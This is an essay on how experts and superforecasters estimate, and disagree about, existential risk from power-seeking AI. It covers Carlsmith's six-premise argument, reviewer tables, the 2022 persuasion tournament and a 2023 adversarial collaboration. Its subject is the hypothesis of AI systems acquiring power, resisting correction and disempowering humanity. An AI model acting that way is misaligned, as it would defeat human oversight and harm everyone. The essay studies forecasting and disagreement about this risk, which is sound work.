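The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would do for them.

Carlsmith worries about such systems because power helps with almost any goal. A system with goals its makers did not intend could therefore have a reason to acquire power and stop people from taking it back. AI safety researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

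Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Why he wasn't more confident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | This was his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report. |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | Collections of specialized systems might do the same work. |
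| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | Training might remove the dangerous tendencies, and testing might expose them. |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Smaller accidents would probably come first, and people might respond to them. |
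| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from losing control of the world. |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | He hadn't thought about this one very much. |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach, so people could survive one.

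Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on his 5% estimate. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't say which premises' probabilities he had changed.

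### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy sent the reviewers a questionnaire that asked for objections as well as probabilities. Aschenbrenner's answers, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), are dated August 10, four months after the draft came out. Twelve reviewers agreed to publish their reviews. They included four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two were anonymous, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

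The numbered columns are the six premises.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | None given | >80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
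| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
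| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |

The reviewers had seen Carlsmith's figures, and some may have used them as a starting point. Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4, and four reviewers repeated Carlsmith's 80% for incentives. If some reviewers did start from his figures, the group would probably have disagreed even more without seeing them.

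Two reviewers who gave the same overall figure could still disagree sharply about the premises behind it. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but a 95% chance of trillion-dollar damage if the first three premises held. The engineer put these chances at 90% and 10%.

### How small differences multiply

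In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, called the report much clearer than almost everything else on the subject and agreed with a large part of it. He described himself as "somewhat more 'optimistic'" than Carlsmith. The probabilities he gave multiply to 0.4%, about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's figure.

The gap between Garfinkel and Lifland is wider still. Dividing Lifland's probability by Garfinkel's at each premise shows where it comes from.

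| Premise | Lifland | Garfinkel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 30% | 2.2 |
| 2. Incentives to build them | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 |
| All six | 30% | 0.4% | 74 |

Premises 3 and 5 account for most of the gap. If the two men agreed on both, their overall estimates would differ by a factor of 5.6 instead of 74.

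None of Garfinkel's six figures is below 15%, and none of Lifland's is above 95%. On average, the two reviewers' figures differ by a factor of about two per premise, but doubling a number six times multiplies it by 64. Two people can therefore accept the way an argument is divided up and find each other's answers to each question fairly reasonable, yet reach very different conclusions.

Reviewers who want to compromise by averaging also have to choose what to average. If Garfinkel and Lifland took the plain average of their final estimates, they would get 15%, but if they averaged their probabilities for each premise and then multiplied, they would get 5.9%.

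Thorstad's estimate is low mostly because he rejected two steps almost completely, rather than because modest differences accumulated. He gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% because he wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, and premise 5 a probability of 0.5% because he doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. Lifland's figure is about 1.4 million times as high as Thorstad's, and these two premises alone contribute a factor of 120,000.

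Garfinkel also found instrumental convergence the least convincing part. He disliked talk of an AI system's "objectives", and he thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. He also expected large collections of separate parts to do many important tasks. Thousands of people and many pieces of software, rather than a single mind, developed the International Space Station. If automated engineering works like that, comparisons with human psychology or evolution may be misleading.

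Carlsmith wrote replies into Garfinkel's review. He agreed that individual humans don't perform most of the tasks in question, called one of the points about separate parts important and useful, and said he would feel more optimistic if power-seeking came only from the way parts interacted. But he answered that developers who can't program a skill by hand must train a network to do it, so much of the thinking might still take place inside the parts, where it is hard to inspect. By this stage each man knew the other's considerations, but they still differed over how much weight to give them, and further evidence may not resolve that kind of disagreement.

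Some of the gap comes from vagueness. Garfinkel said he could not quite picture a world in which humanity had lost power, and asked whether a society run by emulated human minds would count. Carlsmith replied that it would depend on whether the emulations were human and how deliberately people had handed over control. Premise 6 is largely a question of values. Aschenbrenner gave it 50% because he thought the values of AI systems that escaped correction might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours. He and Carlsmith could agree on every event up to 2070 and still disagree about whether the outcome was a catastrophe.

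The published figures all date from after the reviewers had read the report, so we can't tell from them how much it changed anyone's views. Garfinkel did say that the section on why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than the other sections did. He said he had already met many of the other points in earlier drafts and conversations.

### The superforecasters

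The reviewers were mostly people who worked on AI risk or related philosophical questions. To get a different kind of reader, Open Philanthropy signed a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. Twenty-one of them reviewed the report, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without. They worked alone at first, and Good Judgment collected their estimates in September 2022. It then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and some other superforecasters joined. Everyone could revise their estimates in a final round in May 2023.

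| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, median | Superforecasters, May 2023, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
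| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the first half of Carlsmith's argument more likely than he did. In May 2023 their medians for the first three premises multiplied to 42%, twice his 21%. With the fourth premise included, they put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at about 10%, close to his 14%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether people could recover from such a disaster, rather than about whether AI is dangerous. He thought there would be a 40% chance that humanity permanently lost power after one, and they thought the chance would be 5%.

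The superforecasters didn't agree with one another either. When they worked alone, one gave an overall probability of zero and another gave 15%. One gave two answers because they saw two ways to read "strategic awareness", and another wrote "20% or around 0%". Newcomers had joined by the second round, so the change between rounds does not show how much the forecasters persuaded one another.

On broader questions, the group gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking, would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future by 2200. That figure is higher than their 1% estimate, but it covers 130 more years and assumes that AGI arrives.

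Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The written reviews hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where they have less of a track record. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. He also saw premise 6 as a matter of ethics, on which he had little reason to defer to forecasters.

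Carlsmith did accept that the superforecasters' low numbers should make him a little less worried, since high numbers would have made him more worried. The size of the change depends on what he had expected, and he thought he would have predicted low numbers. This is a fair defense of a small change, but he admitted he hadn't written down a prediction beforehand. He had also noted in the original report that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, who were far more worried about it than most people.

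### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Several readers thought the report's format had lowered its estimate. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain give each step a middling probability. Multiplying six steps at about 50% each gives 1.6%, while multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspected that it reflected the format more than the evidence.

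Yudkowsky had named this the "multiple-stage fallacy" in an earlier post about the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's estimates for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

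Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply the probabilities of successive stages tend to make three mistakes. First, they fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. A candidate who has won four contests is probably stronger than anyone had thought, so his chances in the fifth should rise. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. Third, they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

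Soares added that the report makes catastrophe depend on every step happening, when it could equally well make survival depend on every step. For example, humanity might survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone who gave these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had a 22.5% chance of surviving. These aren't Soares's own estimates, but they illustrate how the same cautious habits can produce a risk of 5% or of 77.5%, depending on which outcome has to meet every condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's report, which requires six conditions to hold together, with a later essay by Soares, which treats any one of several conditions as enough for disaster.

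Carlsmith had expected some of this. He calls the product of the six probabilities a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two to allow for that. In an appendix he cut the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only a weak check, because he had deliberately kept his answers consistent.

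Carlsmith's better reply was that some events really do need many things to happen. The chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them is tiny, and we should estimate it by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Doing this well means identifying the steps an argument actually has. He thought almost any story about AI taking power must include large-scale damage and a loss of human control, so requiring those premises excluded few other routes to a takeover. He also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, because humanity might get through with less than 20 years to prepare. But he granted that he might have treated premises 4 and 5 as more independent than they are. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, complete loss of control may be more likely than he had allowed.

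The Trump example can't show how common the mistake is, because Yudkowsky chose it after the forecast had gone wrong. He had also used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that freezing people for later revival would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each of his probabilities depend on the earlier ones, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another commenter recalled that top forecasters in an earlier tournament had used the method all the time.

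The reviews offer some evidence on this, since people could give an overall estimate that differed from the product of their answers on the premises. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether theirs did. Most gave something close to the product, but a few gave much more. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to 0.007%, yet that person's overall estimate was 5%, about 700 times as high. Another's multiply to 0.4%, against an overall estimate of 15%. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%. These people either thought the premises left out a lot or did not believe their own answers. The objection clearly applies to them, and it is hard to know which of their two numbers to use.

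The six-step format does much less to explain why the reviewers disagreed with one another, since they all used it. Soares got 69% with six steps and had got 77% with three, and he thought both figures were too low. Changing the format moved his estimate by eight percentage points, while he and Carlsmith were 64 points apart on the same six premises. Dividing the argument differently would not have settled which precedent they should trust. Soares expected governments and companies to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had done with Covid, while Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

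### What the reviewers have said since

Most of the figures in these tables are several years old. Among the reviewers mentioned in the news of late 2026, only Nanda has given a new probability, "at least 10%" for human extinction. His earlier 9% was for a broader kind of catastrophe by 2070, so we can't tell from the two figures whether he has become more worried. Soares published a book with Yudkowsky in 2025, and its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes his position clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published new dates for when strong AGI will arrive, which are relevant mainly to premise 1.

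Aschenbrenner has changed his mind about that premise more visibly than any other reviewer. In 2021 he gave APS systems a 25% chance of being possible by 2070. In 2024, after working at OpenAI, he argued in a series of essays that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027.

Agreement on premise 1 would change some reviewers' estimates much more than others. If all the reviewers accepted it and kept their other answers, Wallace's estimate would rise from about 2% to 17%, while the anonymous engineer's would rise only to 2.5%. Lifland's would be 46% and Garfinkel's 1.4%, still a factor of 34 apart.

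## The 2022 tournament that paid people to persuade each other

Carlsmith's twelve reviewers sent him their probabilities separately and had no particular reason to persuade one another. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to make forecasts more accurate, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament put experts and superforecasters on the same teams and offered cash to those who argued best. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) reported large disagreements among the 169 participants and very little convergence.

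### Four stages over four months

The tournament ran from June through October 2022. About half the participants were superforecasters. The rest were domain experts from universities, companies and think tanks, most of whom worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and one of the organizers, said they spent about six months writing definitions so that people who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

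Participants first made their forecasts alone. Next they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. The organizers then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, the teams looked at one another's forecasts, and everyone could revise their own once more. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

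Participants made their first forecasts privately, but they had background material on AI that listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated the published figures of 5% to 10% as the most pessimistic answer a sensible person could give.

Every participant had to estimate the chance of disaster from AI, nuclear war and other sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024. According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament had 59 questions in all, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

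### Rewards for forecasts nobody can check

For the shorter-range questions, the organizers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe. One simple version gives forecasters a penalty equal to the square of the gap between their forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 30%, but 0.25 if she says 10% or 50%.

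Paying people for accurate forecasts doesn't work for human extinction by 2100. Few people will wait 78 years for a bonus, and the incentive would be tiny even if they were paid immediately. If the largest possible fine were $1,000, someone who believed the risk was 3% but reported 0.38% would expect to lose only 69 cents by doing so.

A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The tournament instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Participants gave their own estimates for 2100, then predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. The organizers could score those predictions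 as soon as the tournament ended.

This might encourage careful thinking. If someone has to guess the typical answer of a group of good forecasters she can't see, and she expects them to weigh the evidence well, her best guess about their answer is also her best guess about the question. This works only if she respects the group. Karger gave the example of guessing how a random person in New York City would answer a difficult question, where she might guess 50% whatever she believed herself.

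Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions whose answers they could check. They rewarded a third of the participants for predicting what happened and a third for predicting what superforecasters would say, and gave the rest no reward for accuracy. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both beat the third.

Reciprocal scoring has a weakness when people distrust the group whose answers they are predicting. A participant who thinks superforecasters underrate AI risk earns the most by predicting their low figure, and can then give any figure as her own estimate. The organizers' main results for 2100 are these unrewarded personal estimates. The predictions of others' answers are still useful because they show how well people understood those who disagreed with them.

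There was also money for persuasion. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives the median final forecasts. In the first two rows, "experts" means all the domain experts, and in the next three it means specialists in AI or nuclear risk.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
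|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6.3 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | About 0.004% | 0 | 1 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* correctly described the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points. In terms of odds, though, they differed almost as much about extinction from nuclear war as from AI. The gap on AI looks much wider in percentage points partly because both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

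Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about engineered pathogens, which have no historical record to start from, than about natural ones. Experts put the chance of a major plague from a natural pathogen at 8%, and superforecasters at 4%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that history gives a rough rate for such plagues, and that the groups tended to agree wherever they had this kind of record. Both groups also expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

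One biology expert recalled failing to convince superforecasters that new techniques had made engineered pathogens more dangerous, partly because the tournament had a policy against sharing hazardous information. Such secrecy probably explains little of the gap on AI.

The near-perfect agreement about natural causes also counts against the idea that experts give higher numbers for every kind of disaster. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Karger suggested that they might share a general belief about how fragile the world is. He added that the risks themselves may be connected, since better AI could make it easier to build a biological weapon. He said the tournament couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

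### Where the two groups parted on AI

Superforecasters often argued that killing everyone would be extraordinarily difficult. About two million people live in the Sahara, and several teams noted that uncontacted tribes could survive almost anything. An extinction that left fewer than 5,000 people alive would require an AI to hunt down villagers who posed no threat to it, and it would have little reason to do so.

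Judging by the medians, this argument seems to explain only a small part of the gap. If every extinction also counts as a catastrophe, the superforecasters' figures imply about an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, and the experts' figures imply 25%. These two probabilities differ by a factor of 1.4, while the estimates for catastrophe differ by a factor of 5.6. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

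The groups were closer on how fast AI would improve. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed much more about what such systems would do to the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

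The agreement about progress depended partly on how AGI was defined. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 when it was defined as cheap systems that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound change. When asked to assume that AGI would exist by then, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups' odds fell only from about 9 to about 6, so most of the gap remained.

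The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report around the same time also doubted the later steps toward catastrophe more than the arrival of powerful AI.

### How far the discussion moved them

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash". The clearest change was in the forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100.

| | Private first forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
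| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Ratio of odds | 12.7 | 8.1 |

The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points but by less than a fifth in log odds, which better measure how much of the disagreement about evidence the discussion settled.

Only the experts moved toward the other group. Their median moved 55% of the way toward the superforecasters' first figure in percentage points, or 29% in log odds. That is not far from the 39% average weight that people give advice in psychology experiments. The superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts, which is an odd response to four months of hearing from people who are more worried, although ideal reasoners can do this when the other side's estimate is lower than they had expected.

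Persuasion may not have caused the shift in the experts' median forecast either. Karger said news about AI safety work was another possible cause. He also warned against taking the statistical test of the change too seriously, because it treated the forecasts as independent even though team members had been talking to each other. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger's impression was that those who left would not have changed their forecasts much.

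### Disagreement inside each group

Comparing medians hides most of the disagreement. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, the lowest among Carlsmith's reviewers, would not have put him in the most skeptical tenth of these superforecasters, though he was estimating a different event.

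The 29 AI experts were far apart even at the more familiar end of the scale. Two gave extremely low answers, and the others were spread fairly evenly from about one in 1,000 to near certainty. Differences between answers like one in a billion and one in a trillion may mean little, because people have no experience of such numbers. But estimates of 0.1% and 90% differ by a factor of about 9,000 in odds, while the two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight.

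We can therefore infer rather little about a participant's estimate from whether they were an expert or a superforecaster. It is also hard to blame the whole disagreement on superforecasters' ignorance of AI, because the people the organizers had classed as AI experts disagreed with each other even after spending the second stage talking only to other experts.

### The confirmation-seeking explanation

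In the tournament's journal paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. They write that it would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians working methodically through faint clues about the distant future, but less so if people have limited reasoning ability and look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they run little risk of an embarrassing mistake.

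On this account, someone with a strong view on whether AI is dangerous will still be careful when forecasting a test score for 2024, because everyone will soon know the answer. But nobody will correct her forecast for 2100 during her working life, so she can accept each argument that supports her view and look for faults in each one that doesn't, without ever noticing that she has been unfair.

Karger and colleagues support this with two findings. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-term forecasts but not especially extreme short-term ones. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

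The confirmation-seeking account predicts the first finding, but many careful reasoners would produce it too. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano expected much the same near future but disagreed about whether everyone would die. Karger compared the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve, which look alike at first. Someone who believes in the curve should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extraordinary ones for 2100. The short-range questions were therefore a poor test of who was right. When many of them came due, the experts' accuracy on them had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk.

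The second finding is harder to explain by differences in priors. A Bayesian with an unusual prior can keep an extreme estimate, but after months of discussion she should know that it is extreme. If she still overestimates how much others agree with her, she has probably not listened closely enough to what they said. Some of the error has an innocent explanation, because participants saw their own teammates' forecasts and not the overall figures they had to predict. Someone who listened carefully on an unusually worried team could still have guessed too high.

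Both findings are about worried people, but confirmation-seeking could equally keep a skeptic at one in a billion. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. Arithmetic may partly explain this. If everyone assumes that others think roughly as they do, and the true median is 1%, someone at 30% will guess about 29 percentage points too high, while someone at one in a billion will be off by only about one point. Superforecasters also had an advantage because many of them already knew one another. They were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' answers, but no better at predicting experts' answers.

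Bayesians with different priors, or different views about what evidence means, would also have failed to converge, a possibility the paper leaves out when it contrasts Bayesians with people who seek confirmation. The correlation between people's estimates for AI, nuclear war and biological threats fits this explanation well, since a belief that the world is fragile would raise all three. The tournament is good evidence that participants were not ideal reasoners with a common prior. It is weaker evidence about whether they lacked ideal reasoning or a common prior, and they probably lacked both.

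### Whether a better tournament would have worked

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. Teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another participant had often had productive arguments in conversation but probably never in a comment thread, and kept wanting to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

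Karger followed the discussions as they happened. He thought some were excellent, and compared others to two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Sometimes an expert would cite the estimates of Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who published a book on existential risk in 2020. A superforecaster would reply that this was one random philosopher's opinion, and they would make no further progress.

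Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, gave an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He thought the organizers had spread people's effort too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. That made the problem look solvable, but McCluskey suspected the person had other objections that the two of them never got around to discussing.

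The institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants. This makes it less likely that a little more effort from everyone would have closed the gap. It doesn't settle the matter, because the most active participants may have been unusually committed to their views.

McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He said that many superforecasters saw recent progress as another round of hype, and that he had not come prepared to argue with intelligent people who believed that. A more skeptical participant complained that the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with serious criticism of their arguments. Each may have been right that the other side was poorly informed, in which case months of discussion could have given either side little reason to change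 its mind.

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 500 people applied, and the organizers chose among them mainly by publications and work history. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. Selection may also have narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and he suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce those risks to take part.

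Weak incentives are a less convincing explanation. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considered whether people had given low estimates because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world. He pointed out that most of the money was for other things, including good arguments and predictions of what others would say. At such low probabilities, he added, nobody stood to gain much by distorting an answer. But incentives that weak also wouldn't make anyone work hard on an estimate of 0.38%. The prizes for persuasion rewarded useful arguments, and nobody earned anything by admitting that a long-range estimate had been wrong.

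The participants may also have had little practice with small probabilities. When the organizers asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. After the same people saw a list of rare events with their probabilities, their median fell to one in 30 million. Karger had not tried this on the experts or the superforecasters, whose answers might be much steadier. Still, two people who were similarly worried could have written down very different figures.

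The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts may be out of date. But that can't explain why the participants failed to agree in 2022, since they all made their forecasts before the release. When the institute went back to some of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of the more capable GPT-4, most kept their estimates.

Alexander seems to have moved further than most of the participants. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and felt some obligation to defer to a large group of experts and proven forecasters. McCluskey's account of the arguments they had used made him less willing to defer. He settled on 20% to 25%, which cut his odds by a factor of 1.5 to 2. He joked that he was following the experts and superforecasters by refusing to go any lower.

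Karger said that in another tournament he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. He and his colleagues tried this in 2023 with 22 people and a single subject, AI.

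## The eight-week collaboration of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute's next attempt covered only AI, not the many other subjects of the 2022 tournament. It also replaced the tournament format with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would settle the matter, instead of trying to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people did this for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and ended almost as far apart as they had begun.

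### Who took part and what they did

Eleven "skeptics" came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The organizers picked people who had given good reasons for their forecasts and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

The other 11 were "concerned" participants, whom the organizers expected to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested the first candidates. The organizers then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI.

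The labels are a little misleading because many of the skeptics were also worried. One thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

The skeptics began by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussions turned combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

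The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people were alive.

### How far they moved

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants' median | 25% | 20% |
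| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Ratio of odds | 333 | 208 |

The groups started with the same median estimates as the imaginary Ruth and Sam. The gap between them shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds. On that scale, the concerned group's median moved 5% of the way toward the skeptics' starting median, and the skeptics' median moved 3% of the way toward the concerned group's. Both shifts were far below the 39% average in the advice experiments.

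Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. The same participant held the median estimate in the concerned group at the start and at the end, so the fall from 25% to 20% is one person's change of mind. That participant lowered the estimate because people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Another participant went from 60% to 30%, partly for the same reason, and a third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation.

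Three of the more concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. One gave no reason. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding evidence that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly for other human species than that participant had thought.

The last participant, whose estimate fell from 65% to 55%, did give the forum some credit. But this participant had also come to assign a 10% chance to AI taking over without driving people extinct, which didn't count as an existential catastrophe. The 10 points had moved from one disaster to another, so the participant hadn't become more optimistic in any ordinary sense.

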